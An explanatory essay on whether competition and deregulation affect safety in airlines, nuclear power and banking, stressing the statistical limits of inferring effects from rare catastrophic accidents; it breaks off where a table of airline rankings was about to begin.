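# Inferring the Safety Effects of Market Structure from Rare Catastrophic Accidents

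## The question and the records used to answer it

Market structure means how many firms compete in an industry, how large their market shares are, how easily others can enter, and who owns the firms. Since the late 1970s, economists and government agencies have asked whether changing the market structure of a dangerous industry makes it more or less safe. They have mainly studied the records of US airlines and nuclear power plants. Much of the difficulty is that the accidents that matter most, such as reactor meltdowns, are so rare that these records contain very few of them. People who write about the companies building the most advanced AI systems often cite the same evidence by analogy.

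Critics of deregulation argue that competition lowers profits and leads firms to spend too little on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of airline research, lists this among the main arguments for restoring economic regulation. The opposing view is that accidents and breakdowns cost a firm money, so competition gives firms a reason to be careful. When price-regulated utilities sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent power producers, some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management to make the plants safer (Hausman 2014, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*).

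The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and enforces their safety rules, had heard both arguments before the sales began. In the comments summarized in its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997), public-interest groups warned of deferred investment. Many other commenters replied that a market rewards owners for having their plants available to run, which gives them a reason to keep up preventive maintenance. In *Economic Deregulation of the Electric Utility Industry*, a speech to nuclear company executives, the NRC's chairman, Jackson (1997), named the pressure to be a low-cost producer as a root cause of safety deficiencies at several reactors. Utilities still owned those reactors, so the pressure did not depend on a sale.

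### How competition could change safety

Economists have described several ways competition could affect safety, one of which is by lowering profits. Savage (2003) points out in *Deregulation and Safety* that a firm pays for equipment and training up front, but the benefit, fewer crashes, is spread over many years. A firm that cannot borrow easily must pay for safety out of current earnings, and may postpone the spending when earnings fall. Competition that lowers profits would then lower safety. But deregulation does not always lower profits. US railroads became financially healthier and spent more on track once they were free to set their own prices and drop loss-making lines, so for them the same mechanism favored safety.

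Limited liability works differently, because it changes what a firm stands to lose. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who might cause $100,000 of harm but, if uninsured, would escape $70,000 of the liability. For this person, 70% of the premium for full insurance would cover a loss they would never bear, so buying less insurance, or none, can be rational. Someone uninsured would then treat the $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one when deciding how much care to take. Similarly, a firm near bankruptcy can save money on maintenance and training today and leave the victims of a crash to claim against a company with no assets. If competition pushes more firms to that point, or brings in entrants with few assets, care should fall. When the potential accident is a catastrophe, financially healthy firms have the same problem, since the harm may exceed everything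 they own.

Reputation might protect customers who cannot observe safety, but fierce competition can weaken that protection. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, show that the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest only if the price stays far enough above cost. Suppose an airline could save $5 million by skimping on maintenance before passengers noticed, and that its reputation brings in an extra $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the reputation is worth $10 million, so skimping loses money. If competition cuts the extra income to $400,000 a year, the reputation is worth only $4 million and skimping is profitable. Easy entry can also attract what Savage calls "fly-by-night" firms, which charge the price of a safe service, provide an unsafe one and leave before customers find out.

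The main reason to expect competition to improve safety is that shutdowns cost owners money. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a great deal when it stands idle. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each sells for $20 more than it costs to generate, a day's outage loses the owner $480,000. A utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs loses less. Hausman suggests that this difference led the new owners to improve management and maintenance. Hausman adds that the mechanism relies on a safety regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it may fail at a plant nearing closure, which has few future profits to protect. The incentive is also to prevent faults that stop production, whereas a hidden defect in an emergency system may cost the owner nothing until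 an emergency occurs.

Liability law can work in the same direction. *Social Efficiency and Corporate Behavior* (1987), a law review article, sets out the standard model, in which producers who must pay for the injuries they cause invest in safety to remain competitive. This argument does not apply to judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for those injuries.

Theory therefore gives no general answer. Rose observes that several of these models can generate a link between a firm's finances and its safety, but none implies that the link must exist. And if safety regulation requires more than an airline would choose for itself, a moderate change in competition may change only how willing the airline is to comply. We need evidence to determine how large each effect is and which is larger.

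### Why airlines and reactors

That evidence requires a large change in market structure at a known date, in an industry that records its accidents. US aviation had such a change in 1978. Until then, the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares and routes. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* directed it to rely on competition instead, and encouraged new carriers to enter. Congress also declared that the change should bring "no diminution" of air safety, and ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on the effect, using data on accidents, incidents and violations of safety rules. An early report was the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act* (1980). Airline deregulation left no comparison group, but when the reactors were sold, from the late 1990s, about half of the plants stayed with price-regulated utilities. Researchers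 could therefore compare the two groups over the same years.

The evidence depends on which industries are studied. The NRC commissioned case studies of US aviation, US railroads and British nuclear power to learn how electricity deregulation might affect reactor safety. V. M. Bier and colleagues published the studies in 2001 as *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*. They left out telecommunications, where safety is a secondary concern, and trucking, which is less centralized and less technically sophisticated than nuclear power. One reason they gave for choosing aviation and rail was that accident statistics existed. An industry with an equal risk of disaster but without those statistics would have been much harder to study this way.

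Bier and colleagues also stress that none of their three cases involved deregulating safety. *Economic deregulation* removes government control over prices, routes or entry but leaves safety rules in force. The airline and reactor records are therefore evidence about competition among firms that inspectors supervise, and much weaker evidence about competition without inspectors.

### Rates, counts and chance

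In aviation statistics, an *accident* involves deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an *incident* is a hazardous event without any of these. Counts of either mean little without the *exposure*, the amount of activity that could have produced them. Researchers usually measure exposure in departures for airlines and in years of operation for reactors. The *accident rate* is the number of accidents divided by the exposure. An airline with two accidents in 1 million departures has a rate of 2 per million, while a smaller rival with one accident in 200,000 departures has a higher rate of 5 per million.

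Even a correct rate does not fix the number of accidents in a given year. Take an imaginary country whose airlines make 1 million departures a year at a true rate of 3 accidents per million, which is also the overall rate that Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, reports for a sample of large US airlines in 1980–86. The usual description of such counts is the *Poisson model*. It treats accidents as independent events, and the expected count, written λ, is the rate times the exposure. The probability of exactly *k* accidents is

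P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

If λ stays at 3, the country will have no accidents in about one year in 20 and six or more in about one year in 12. Newspapers could therefore report a great improvement in safety one year and a crisis the next, even though the underlying danger had not changed.

Now suppose the country deregulates its airlines and has five accidents in 1 million departures the following year. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. Here, the standard exact method gives an interval from 1.6 to 11.7 accidents per million departures, which includes both the old rate of 3 per million and a rate three times as high.

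Such a result, in which the data are consistent with no effect, is a *null finding*. It is easy to misread as proof that nothing changed. In 1980 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that deregulation appeared to have left air safety unchanged, and cited a study by the Secretary of Transportation that had found no evidence of harm. At most two years had passed since the act, so a study was likely to find no evidence of harm even if deregulation had caused some.

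*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose deregulation raised the imaginary country's accident rate by half, from 3 to 4.5 per million. A researcher who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm can declare an increase only if there are at least seven accidents in the year. At the higher rate, that happens in only 17% of years, so the test would miss the increase about five times out of six. With ten years of data at the same rates, the threshold becomes 40 accidents and the power rises to about 79%, but aircraft, airports and rules can also change over a decade.

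Such changes are *confounders*, meaning that they accompany changes in market structure and also affect safety. If deregulation raised the accident rate by 20% while better aircraft cut it by 40%, the rate would fall from 3 to 2.16 per million. In a simple before-and-after comparison, deregulation would appear to have cut the accident rate by 28%, when it had actually raised it. The NRC's 2001 study raises this possibility for aviation, where decades of improving technology may have hidden damage from deregulation. Safety regulation can also be a confounder. Savage notes that Congress passed a series of truck safety laws in the years after it deregulated trucking, so the later fall in crash rates cannot simply be attributed to competition.

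Because accidents are rare, researchers often use a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure well in place of one they cannot. Rose's sample had 87 reported incidents per million departures in 1981–86, compared with 3 accidents. Under the Poisson model, the typical random variation in a count is about its square root, which is 9 (roughly 11%) for a count of 87 and 1.7 (58%) for a count of 3. A 50% rise would therefore stand out in a single year of incidents but not in a single year of accidents. The added precision is useful only if the proxy rises and falls with accident risk. Rose warns that conscientious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so a safer carrier could have a higher reported incident rate.

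### From a market change to a claim about catastrophes

An argument that runs from market structure to catastrophe has four steps:

1. Measure a change in the market.
2. Find out what happened to a safety outcome afterwards.
3. Rule out rival explanations.
4. Draw a conclusion about catastrophes.

A study has to measure the change that its theory is about. A new law, a wave of entrants, a fall in profits and a change of owner can each count as a change in market structure, but they affect safety in different ways. Evidence that poorer airlines have more accidents would support the argument about thin margins. To link those accidents to deregulation, someone would also have to show that deregulation made airlines poorer, a reservation Rose makes about the airline results. The NRC wrote in 1997 that it had found no consistent relationship between the financial health of reactor owners and its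 general safety indicators, but a different measure of safety could give another answer.

Ruling out other explanations usually requires a comparison group. If the rate of unsafe events falls by 30% at plants that were sold and by 20% at plants that were not, the 30% figure alone overstates the effect of the sales. The comparison still depends on the assumption that the rates in both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

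The last step, inferring the risk of catastrophe from minor events, is the hardest to check. Suppose an industry has 100 minor events a year and one in 10,000 escalates into a catastrophe, so it can expect one catastrophe a century. A change in market structure cuts the minor events to 80 a year. If the fraction that escalates stays the same, the expected interval between catastrophes lengthens to 125 years. But if the same change also reduces emergency staff, and two in 10,000 now escalate, the interval shrinks to about 63 years even though the published record improves. Hausman assumes that recorded safety outcomes are correlated with the risk of disaster, and acknowledges that nobody can measure that risk directly. This assumption is reasonable, but counting minor events cannot confirm it, because the count doesn't show what fraction will escalate.

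## Deregulation, entry, profits and ownership as measures of market structure

Researchers studying "competition and safety" have measured at least five things: the date of a deregulation law, the entry of new firms, profit margins, changes of ownership, and market shares. Only market shares measure concentration directly. The other four can vary independently of concentration, so a result about one of them doesn't by itself support a claim about how many firms an industry should have.

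Economists usually measure concentration with the *three-firm share*, which is the combined market share of the three largest firms, or the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly has an index of 10,000. In a country with four airlines of equal size, each given its own routes by a regulator, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500 and no passenger has a choice of airline. If the regulator then opens all the routes and each airline wins a quarter of the traffic on every one, passengers can choose among four airlines, but the index is still 2,500. If price-cutting later drives two of the airlines to merge, the index rises to 3,750, so competition has increased concentration.

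### What each measure compares

A comparison of accident rates before and after a law such as the Airline Deregulation Act combines the effects of everything the law changed. Of the 35 airlines in Rose's 1990 study, nine began scheduled interstate service after 1978, which would tend to lower concentration. But Texas International and Continental combined their operations in 1982, which would tend to raise it. A variable that marks the years after 1978 cannot separate these effects. When Rose added such a variable to the long-run trend in accident rates for the 1991 survey, it made no detectable difference, but this result could conceal opposite effects of entry and mergers.

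Other studies compare new entrants with established airlines. One that Rose reviews found a much higher risk of death on the jet carriers that entered after 1978. But because entrants and incumbents fly in the same market in the same years, this comparison holds market structure constant. It can show that new airlines differ from old ones, perhaps because the new ones are small or inexperienced, but not whether the incumbents, which carried most of the passengers, became safer or more dangerous once they had new rivals.

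Profit margins measure a firm's finances, which depend on much more than competition. A margin can be thin because of a recession, expensive fuel or poor management. Protection from price competition doesn't guarantee a wide margin either. Rose notes that economists argued fare regulation had led airlines to compete on service instead. The cost of better service can use up the profit from high fares. Evidence about margins therefore bears on the theory that financially weak firms neglect safety, regardless of why they are weak.

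A change of owner can alter a plant's incentives without changing market structure. If a utility sells its only reactor to a company that had none, the number of owners stays the same, but the buyer may have to sell the reactor's power at market prices. If one company buys ten reactors from ten utilities, ownership also becomes more concentrated. A comparison of sold and unsold reactors would then mix the effect of market prices with the effect of belonging to a large fleet.

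Market shares avoid these problems, but they depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries of the market. An airline that carries 10% of a country's passengers may carry 80% of the passengers at one airport. Even accurate shares can be a poor guide to how hard firms compete, as the four-airline example shows.

### Profits and accidents at 35 US airlines

For airlines, the main evidence on profits is Rose's 1990 study, which followed 35 large US passenger carriers from 1957 to 1986. Earlier researchers had found little connection between finances and accidents, but their samples were small. Golbe, for example, studied 11 airlines over two four-year periods in the 1960s. Rose had 726 airline-years averaging 1.35 accidents each, or about 980 accidents, of which roughly 120 were fatal.

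The study uses the Poisson model, with a separate expected count for each airline in each year:

E(*n*ᵢₜ) = *D*ᵢₜ × exp(*X*ᵢₜβ)

Here *n*ᵢₜ is the number of accidents airline *i* has in year *t*, and *D*ᵢₜ is its number of departures. The second factor, exp(*X*ᵢₜβ), is its accident rate. *X* is a list of the airline's characteristics, and β contains the weight that the model gives to each. The exponential function keeps the rate above zero. It also makes the effects proportional, so a given rise in profits lowers a high accident rate and a low one by the same percentage. Written out, the basic version is

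*X*ᵢₜβ = year effectₜ + β₂ × operating marginᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₃ × average flight lengthᵢₜ + β₄ × experienceᵢₜ + β₅ × international shareᵢₜ + β₆ × Alaskaᵢ

The *operating margin* is the share of operating revenue left after operating expenses. Rose used the previous year's margin for two reasons. First, an airline loses money and customers after an accident, so this year's accidents could lower this year's profits and make low profits look like a cause of accidents. Second, a cut in maintenance or training probably takes time to affect safety. The other terms control for the distance flown, the airline's accumulated miles, the share of its flights that are international, and the harsher conditions in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

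The *year effects* let the average accident rate vary freely from year to year. They absorb whatever affected all the airlines at once, such as better aircraft or new safety rules, and also any effect that deregulation had on the whole industry. The coefficient on the margin comes from differences among airlines in the same year, so by itself it can't show what happened to safety in 1978.

Rose estimated that coefficient, β₂, at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A one-standard-deviation rise in the operating margin, 7.6 percentage points, was therefore associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower the next year (0.076 × 0.969 ≈ 0.074). For an airline with the sample's average rate in 1981–86, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

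The estimate is imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −2.02 to 0.08, so the same rise in margin could go with anything from a 14% fall in accidents to an increase of just under 1%. Rose also found a slight correlation between an airline's unexplained accidents in successive years, so the true standard error may be a little larger.

The result could also arise because some airlines have managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents. To test this, Rose added *carrier effects*, which compare each airline with its own long-run average. If permanent differences in management had produced the result, it should have disappeared, but the estimated effect became larger and more precise. This is fairly strong evidence that profits themselves matter, though it doesn't rule out causes that change over time within an airline. For example,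 a badly planned expansion could reduce profits one year and lead to accidents the next.

Rose also estimated the effect separately for small, medium and large airlines. With both year and carrier effects included, the results were:

| Airlines, by average departures a year | Number | Coefficient on margin (standard error) | Change in accident rate if margin rises 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: under 75,000 | 15 | −2.777 (0.943) | −13% |
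| Medium: 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −1.803 (0.637) | −9% |
| Large: over 225,000 | 6 | −0.685 (0.580) | −3%, not distinguishable from zero |

Without the carrier effects, the coefficient for large airlines was almost exactly zero. The contrast between the groups is still uncertain, because in the basic model Rose could not reject that all three groups had the same coefficient, although the difference was clearer in reports of less serious incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces air safety rules, may watch them more closely.

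If the contrast is real, thin margins should do less harm in a market where a few large airlines carry nearly everyone than the average for all 35 carriers implies. But this evidence comes from only six companies, among them American, Delta and United. The study also left out commuter airlines, which Rose suspects are more sensitive to financial pressure.

### The missing link to deregulation

Rose notes that applying this result to deregulation would require two more pieces of information. The first is an estimate of how deregulation changed profits. The coefficient of −0.969 implies about 3% more accidents if deregulation cut the average margin by 3 points, and about 3% fewer if it raised the margin by the same amount. Comparing margins before and after 1978 wouldn't isolate this effect, because fuel prices and the state of the economy also changed.

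The effect of even a large fall in profits on accidents would have been hard to see in the national record. A fall of 7.6 points, one standard deviation in Rose's sample, implies about 8% more accidents, while the total accident rate fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, according to Rose's 1991 survey.

It is also unknown whether airlines were spending too little or too much on safety under regulation. If passengers couldn't tell a safe airline from a dangerous one, airlines may already have been spending too little, and further cuts would have made things worse. But high regulated fares may have paid for precautions that cost more than passengers thought they were worth, so somewhat less safety and much cheaper tickets could have left passengers better off. This second possibility is harder to defend for reactors, because most of the people a meltdown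 would harm have no say in how much the owner spends on safety.

Deregulation might also have changed how strongly profits affect safety, for instance by making bankruptcy more likely. Rose tested this by estimating the model separately for the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after. The coefficient on the margin was negative in both periods, but the standard errors doubled, so the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the relationship had changed.

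### Concentration and competition in banking

Research on banking crises offers a better chance to separate concentration from weak competition, because it covers many countries with different markets and rules. *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) uses a sample of 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, with 47 systemic crises. A crisis counts as systemic if, for example, the government freezes deposits or nationalizes banks on a large scale, or if a rescue costs at least 2% of national income. Concentration, measured as the share of bank assets held by a country's three largest banks, averaged 72% and ranged from 19% in the United States to 100% in several African countries.

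Crises were less common in the more concentrated systems. The coefficient on concentration was −1.946, with a standard error of 0.797, in a *logit* model, where coefficients act on the logarithm of the odds of a crisis. A rise of one standard deviation in concentration, about 21 percentage points, lowered the chance of a crisis starting in a given year by about 1 percentage point. This is a large effect because the average chance was only about 4%.

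Beck and colleagues found fewer crises where banking was more concentrated, but this doesn't necessarily mean that competition is dangerous, because they also found fewer crises where banking markets were more open. Crises were more likely where regulators rejected a larger fraction of applications to open a bank, and less likely where the rules gave banks more freedom. If concentration had merely been a sign of weak competition, adding these measures of openness to the analysis should have removed its effect. The effect remained, which suggests that concentration reflected something else.

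The most plausible explanation is bank size. Concentrated systems tend to have larger banks, which can spread their loans over more borrowers and regions. When Beck and colleagues controlled for average bank size and for restrictions on foreign lending, the link between concentration and crises disappeared. They found no support for another popular explanation, that a few banks are easier to supervise than many. They call the evidence on these mechanisms exploratory because their measures of diversification are crude. The diversification explanation would also be hard to apply to nuclear power, because owning more reactors doesn't reduce the damage from a meltdown at one of them.

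The findings on openness are weaker than the one on concentration. The data on rejected applications come from a 1999 survey, taken after the crises they are meant to explain, and cover only 21 of the 47 crises. Beck and colleagues reply that banking rules changed little over time. They could check the timing more directly for concentration by using its level at the start of the data, and the result held with the 20 crises that remained. If both findings are right, a government that blocked new banks to keep its system concentrated would be using a policy associated with more crises.

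Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck (2006) measured competition by how banks behave. In *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, they used the *H-statistic*, the percentage change in a bank's revenue when all its input prices rise by 1%. Under perfect competition, revenue eventually rises by 1% too, so the statistic equals 1. It is zero or less for a monopolist, whose revenue stays the same or falls. Across 38 countries, the more competitive systems had fewer crises, even after they controlled for concentration.

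This result has not held up well. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, reproduced the 2009 result exactly with the original data. With revised figures for the same variables and sample, the effect of competition was small and no longer statistically significant. Marques (2025), in *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking*, a background note for the OECD, still cites the 2009 version as evidence that competition can support stability when suitable safety rules are in place.

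A historical study of entry is less favorable to competition. In the nineteenth-century United States, the capital legally required to open a bank jumped at a cutoff, so some markets were easier to enter than others. Carlson and colleagues (2022) found that banks in the easier markets lent more, which helped the local economy, but also took more risks, according to *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* by Calef, Chzhen and colleagues. The legal cutoff makes this a cleaner test of entry than a comparison of whole countries, but the banks operated under very different rules from today's.

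Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and converted them to *partial correlations*, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant. The average was −0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. By a common rule of thumb in economics, a partial correlation below 0.07 in absolute value is less than a small effect. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, recoded the same studies and added 762 estimates from 35 others. Their average was also −0.001.

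The average is hard to interpret because it combines different measures. About 42% of the estimates in the original collection measured competition by market structure, such as the share held by the three largest banks, and Havránek and Žigraiová counted lower concentration as more competition. Under that rule, the finding that crises are rarer in concentrated systems counts as evidence against competition, while the finding that they are rarer where entry is easier counts as evidence for it. Two such results of equal size would average to zero even if both were correct. Havránek and Žigraiová included the concentration measures for completeness and also ran a separate analysis without them. They conclude that either the good and bad effects of competition cancel out, or existing data and methods can't identify the relationship.

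## What a small number of accidents can show

Banking economists have dozens of crises to study and still disagree about how competition affects stability. Airline crashes and reactor accidents are rarer. However well a study measures market structure, the number of accidents limits how small an effect it can detect. A researcher can calculate that limit before looking at any data.

### How many accidents a comparison needs

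Suppose a country deregulates its airlines, and they make the same number of flights in the ten years after the change as in the ten years before. Under the Poisson model, the expected number of accidents is λ in the earlier period and *r*λ in the later one, where *r* is the factor by which deregulation changed the accident rate. If *n* accidents happen in total, the probability that *k* of them fall in the later period is the probability of getting those two counts divided by the probability of getting *n* overall:

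P(*k* | *n*) = [e^(−λ) λ^(*n*−*k*) / (*n*−*k*)!] × [e^(−*r*λ) (*r*λ)^*k* / *k*!] ÷ [e^(−(1+*r*)λ) ((1+*r*)λ)^*n* / *n*!]

The λ terms cancel, which leaves

P(*k* | *n*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n*−*k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*), where *p* = *r*/(1+*r*)

This is the *binomial distribution*, which also describes *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. If deregulation had no effect, *r* is 1 and the coin is fair. If deregulation doubled the accident rate, each accident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the later period. The test for an effect is therefore whether the split between the periods is too lopsided for a fair coin, which does not require knowing the underlying rate λ.

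With a fair coin, the later period's share of the accidents has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The share is statistically significant at the 5% level, counting lopsided splits in either direction, if it differs from one half by more than about 1.96 of these standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true share *p* must lie beyond it by another 0.84 standard deviations, this time calculated for the biased coin. Solving for *n* gives

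*n* ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1−*p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

| True change in the accident rate | Expected share of accidents in the later period | Total accidents needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 67% | about 68 |
| Rises by 50% | 60% | about 190 |
| Rises by 20% | 55% | about 950 |

Rose's 35 airlines had only about 120 fatal accidents in three decades. If half of the flights had come before deregulation and half after, and nothing else had changed, 120 accidents would have given a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the accident rate, an only slightly better than even chance of detecting a 50% rise, and about a 13% chance of detecting a 20% rise. Detection was harder in practice because only eight of the 30 years came after 1978 and accident rates were falling throughout.

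The most severe accidents are even rarer. *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents* (Barnett and Curtis, 1991) counted the crashes that killed at least 20% of the passengers on board. Established US airlines had ten on domestic jet flights from 1975 to 1989. At that rate, 68 such crashes would take about a century, and 950 would take about 1,400 years.

### What ten crashes can reveal

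Imagine that a new law had changed the market halfway through those 15 years and had doubled the crash rate. A split of eight crashes to two would not be statistically significant, because a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided 11% of the time. Only nine to one or ten to nothing would be enough. If the rate really had doubled, the probability of such a split, with most of the crashes after the law, is

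10 × (2/3)⁹ × (1/3) + (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.087 + 0.017 ≈ 0.10

With ten crashes, a researcher would therefore miss the doubling about nine times in ten. The rest of the time, the researcher would find a statistically significant increase but badly overstate it, because even a nine-to-one split implies that the law multiplied the crash rate by nine, when the true factor was two.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures how much statistically significant estimates overstate a true effect. Its *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of those estimates divided by the size of the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, the ratio is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but it grows quickly once power falls below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, a significant estimate also has a substantial chance of pointing in the wrong direction. If the law had raised the crash rate by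 20%, data on ten crashes would produce a significant result less than 3% of the time, and nearly one in five of those results would suggest that the law had made flying safer.

In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue that these calculations do little to help researchers design or interpret studies. They prefer alternatives such as the *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that would count as statistically significant. For ten crashes divided between two equal periods, that is a ninefold difference. Researchers can use it, like the exaggeration ratio, to see that a significant estimate may be exaggerated, but they don't have to guess the true effect to calculate it.

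Ten crashes can be enough to detect a very large difference. Barnett and Curtis found that the ten aircraft that crashed had 84.7% of their seats occupied on average, compared with 59.4% for domestic jet flights in general. The gap was 3.8 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 times. They estimated that the death risk was over five times as high on flights more than three-quarters full as on emptier ones. They suggest that heavier aircraft may leave pilots less room for error at takeoff, or that crowded flights may be more common in the hours and seasons when flying is more dangerous.

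Even this result may be too large. In 1965–74, when major crashes per flight were three times as common, the corresponding averages were 61% and 53%. Barnett and Curtis suggest that the kinds of crash had changed since then. They may be right, but the effect would also look larger in the later period if that period's smaller sample of crashes exaggerated it.

### Death risk per flight

The number of accidents also depends on which events a researcher counts and whether they all count equally. In a count of fatal accidents, a crash that kills everyone on board counts the same as one that kills a single passenger out of 300. Counting deaths avoids this problem, but if an aircraft flies into a mountain, the death toll depends on how many seats the airline had sold, which has nothing to do with safety.

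Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has long used a measure that avoids both problems. Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel (1979), in *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings*, applied it to 58 airlines. *Death risk per flight* is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

*Q* = *V* / *N*

*N* is the number of flights. *V* is the sum, over all flights, of the fraction of passengers killed, so a crash with no survivors adds 1 and a crash that kills one passenger in five adds 0.2. If four flights out of 10 million have fatal accidents, and on average 60% of their passengers die, then *V* is 2.4 and the death risk, *V*/*N*, is 1 in 4.2 million.

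The measure treats long and short flights alike, which is reasonable because most accidents happen near the ground. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) notes that only one of 15 fatal accidents on US domestic jets from 1987 to 2006 began at cruising altitude. Airlines also score better on the measure when they save passengers, for example with fire-resistant cabin materials or a skillful emergency landing.

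However, death risk per flight varies more by chance than a plain count of fatal accidents. From 1977 to 1986, 16 established US airlines had nine fatal accidents on domestic flights, according to data in *Airline Safety: A Comparative Analysis* (Higgins, 1987), a master's thesis that Barnett supervised. Five of the accidents each killed fewer than 6% of the passengers, so *V* was only 3.76, and the other four accounted for nearly all of it. The typical random variation is about 48% for this *V*, compared with 33% for a count of nine.

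### The airlines that started after deregulation

The dispute over new airlines shows how much can depend on a few crashes. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) compared established US airlines with those that entered the jet market after deregulation. In the figures for 1979–86 given in Rose's 1991 survey, the death risk was 1 in 870,000 flights on the new airlines, more than 13 times the risk of 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. Only three of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, and each had one fatal accident.

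Higgins's thesis, which used slightly different data, shows how the test works. Air Florida had a crash in January 1982 that killed 70 of 74 passengers, and four days later two of 196 passengers died in a World Airways accident. In 1985 a Midwest Express crash killed all 31 passengers. These add up to a *V* of 1.96 in 1.67 million flights, or a death risk of 1 in 855,000. At the established airlines' death risk, 1 in 10.6 million, the same number of flights would have produced a *V* of only 0.158. Higgins treated *V* as roughly a count of major crashes and used the Poisson model to find the probability of two or more:

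1 − e^(−0.158) × (1 + 0.158) ≈ 0.011

If the entrants had been as safe as the established airlines, they would have had a record this bad only about 1% of the time.

That probability is very sensitive to single events. Without one of the two major crashes, it would have been about 15%, too high to call the difference significant. Higgins left out the December 1985 Arrow Air crash because the aircraft was on a military charter. Including it would have reduced the probability to about 0.1%.

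The size of the difference is even less certain than its existence. The exact 95% confidence interval for the entrants' count of three fatal accidents runs from 0.6 to 8.8. At the established airlines' rate of nine fatal accidents in 39.8 million flights, the entrants would have had 0.38 on average. This is below the interval, so the entrants' rate was significantly higher, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 23 times the established airlines' rate. Allowing for chance in the established airlines' nine accidents as well widens the range to between 1.4 and 32 times.

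Three accidents were enough to reveal a difference only because so few were expected. If the entrants' true rate had been double the established one, their expected number of fatal accidents would have been 0.76, and the chance of three or more about 4%. If their true rate had been ten times as high, the expected number would have been 3.8 and the chance of three or more about 73%. A comparison this small would therefore detect a tenfold difference fairly often but almost always miss a doubling, which would still matter a great deal to passengers.

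Barnett and Higgins conclude that US jet travel would probably have become safer still without deregulation, and that the entrants' excess risk cut recent progress by nearly half. The second conclusion holds if progress is measured by the increase in flights per death. Rose reports that the overall risk of death fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, an increase of 4.9 million flights per death. On the established airlines' later record, the increase would have been 9.3 million. But if progress is measured by the fall in risk per flight, the entrants reduced it by only about 16%, because the risk fell from 0.40 to 0.14 per million flights and would otherwise have fallen to 0.08.

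Other researchers counted all accidents, most of which kill nobody, and nearly all found the entrants no worse. Kanafani and Keeler studied accident rates in 1982–85 and found in 1989 that knowing whether an airline was an entrant did not significantly improve their predictions. Evans studied 105 airlines that same year and estimated that entrants had less than half the accident rate of comparable established airlines, perhaps because inspectors watched new airlines more closely. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six safety measures. The exception was the fatal accident rate, which was 0.90 per million departures for the newer group and 0.22 for the established airlines.

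The entrants may have been ordinary airlines with bad luck in a few crashes. Or their accidents may have been no more frequent but more likely to kill. Rose's 1990 study gives the second explanation some support, since it found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, but that experience had little or no effect on accidents overall. There were too few fatal accidents to settle the question.

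The answer also depends on which airlines count as entrants. World Airways had flown charters long before 1978, and Rose asks whether it belongs in the same category as People Express, which was entirely new. Higgins doubted that the sparse data could show whether the entrants were alike in safety. People Express made 523,000 flights without a passenger death, while Midwest Express had its crash within about 11,000 flights. The two main survivors of the group, Midway and America West, had not had a major crash by 1991, which may be partly why they survived.

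The next decade's entrants did better. Barnett and Wang (2000), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, counted one fatal accident in 3 million flights by new airlines in 1987–96, and 15 in more than 52 million flights by established airlines. At the established airlines' rate, the expected number for the new airlines was 0.87, close to the one they had. The two decades together support the claim that the first wave of entrants had a worse record of fatal accidents, but they do not establish that new airlines are generally 13 times as dangerous as established ones.

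### Rankings that do not last

If a single crash can change the comparison between groups of airlines, it matters even more for one airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* ranks eight major US airlines by death risk in three overlapping decades, where 1 is the safest:

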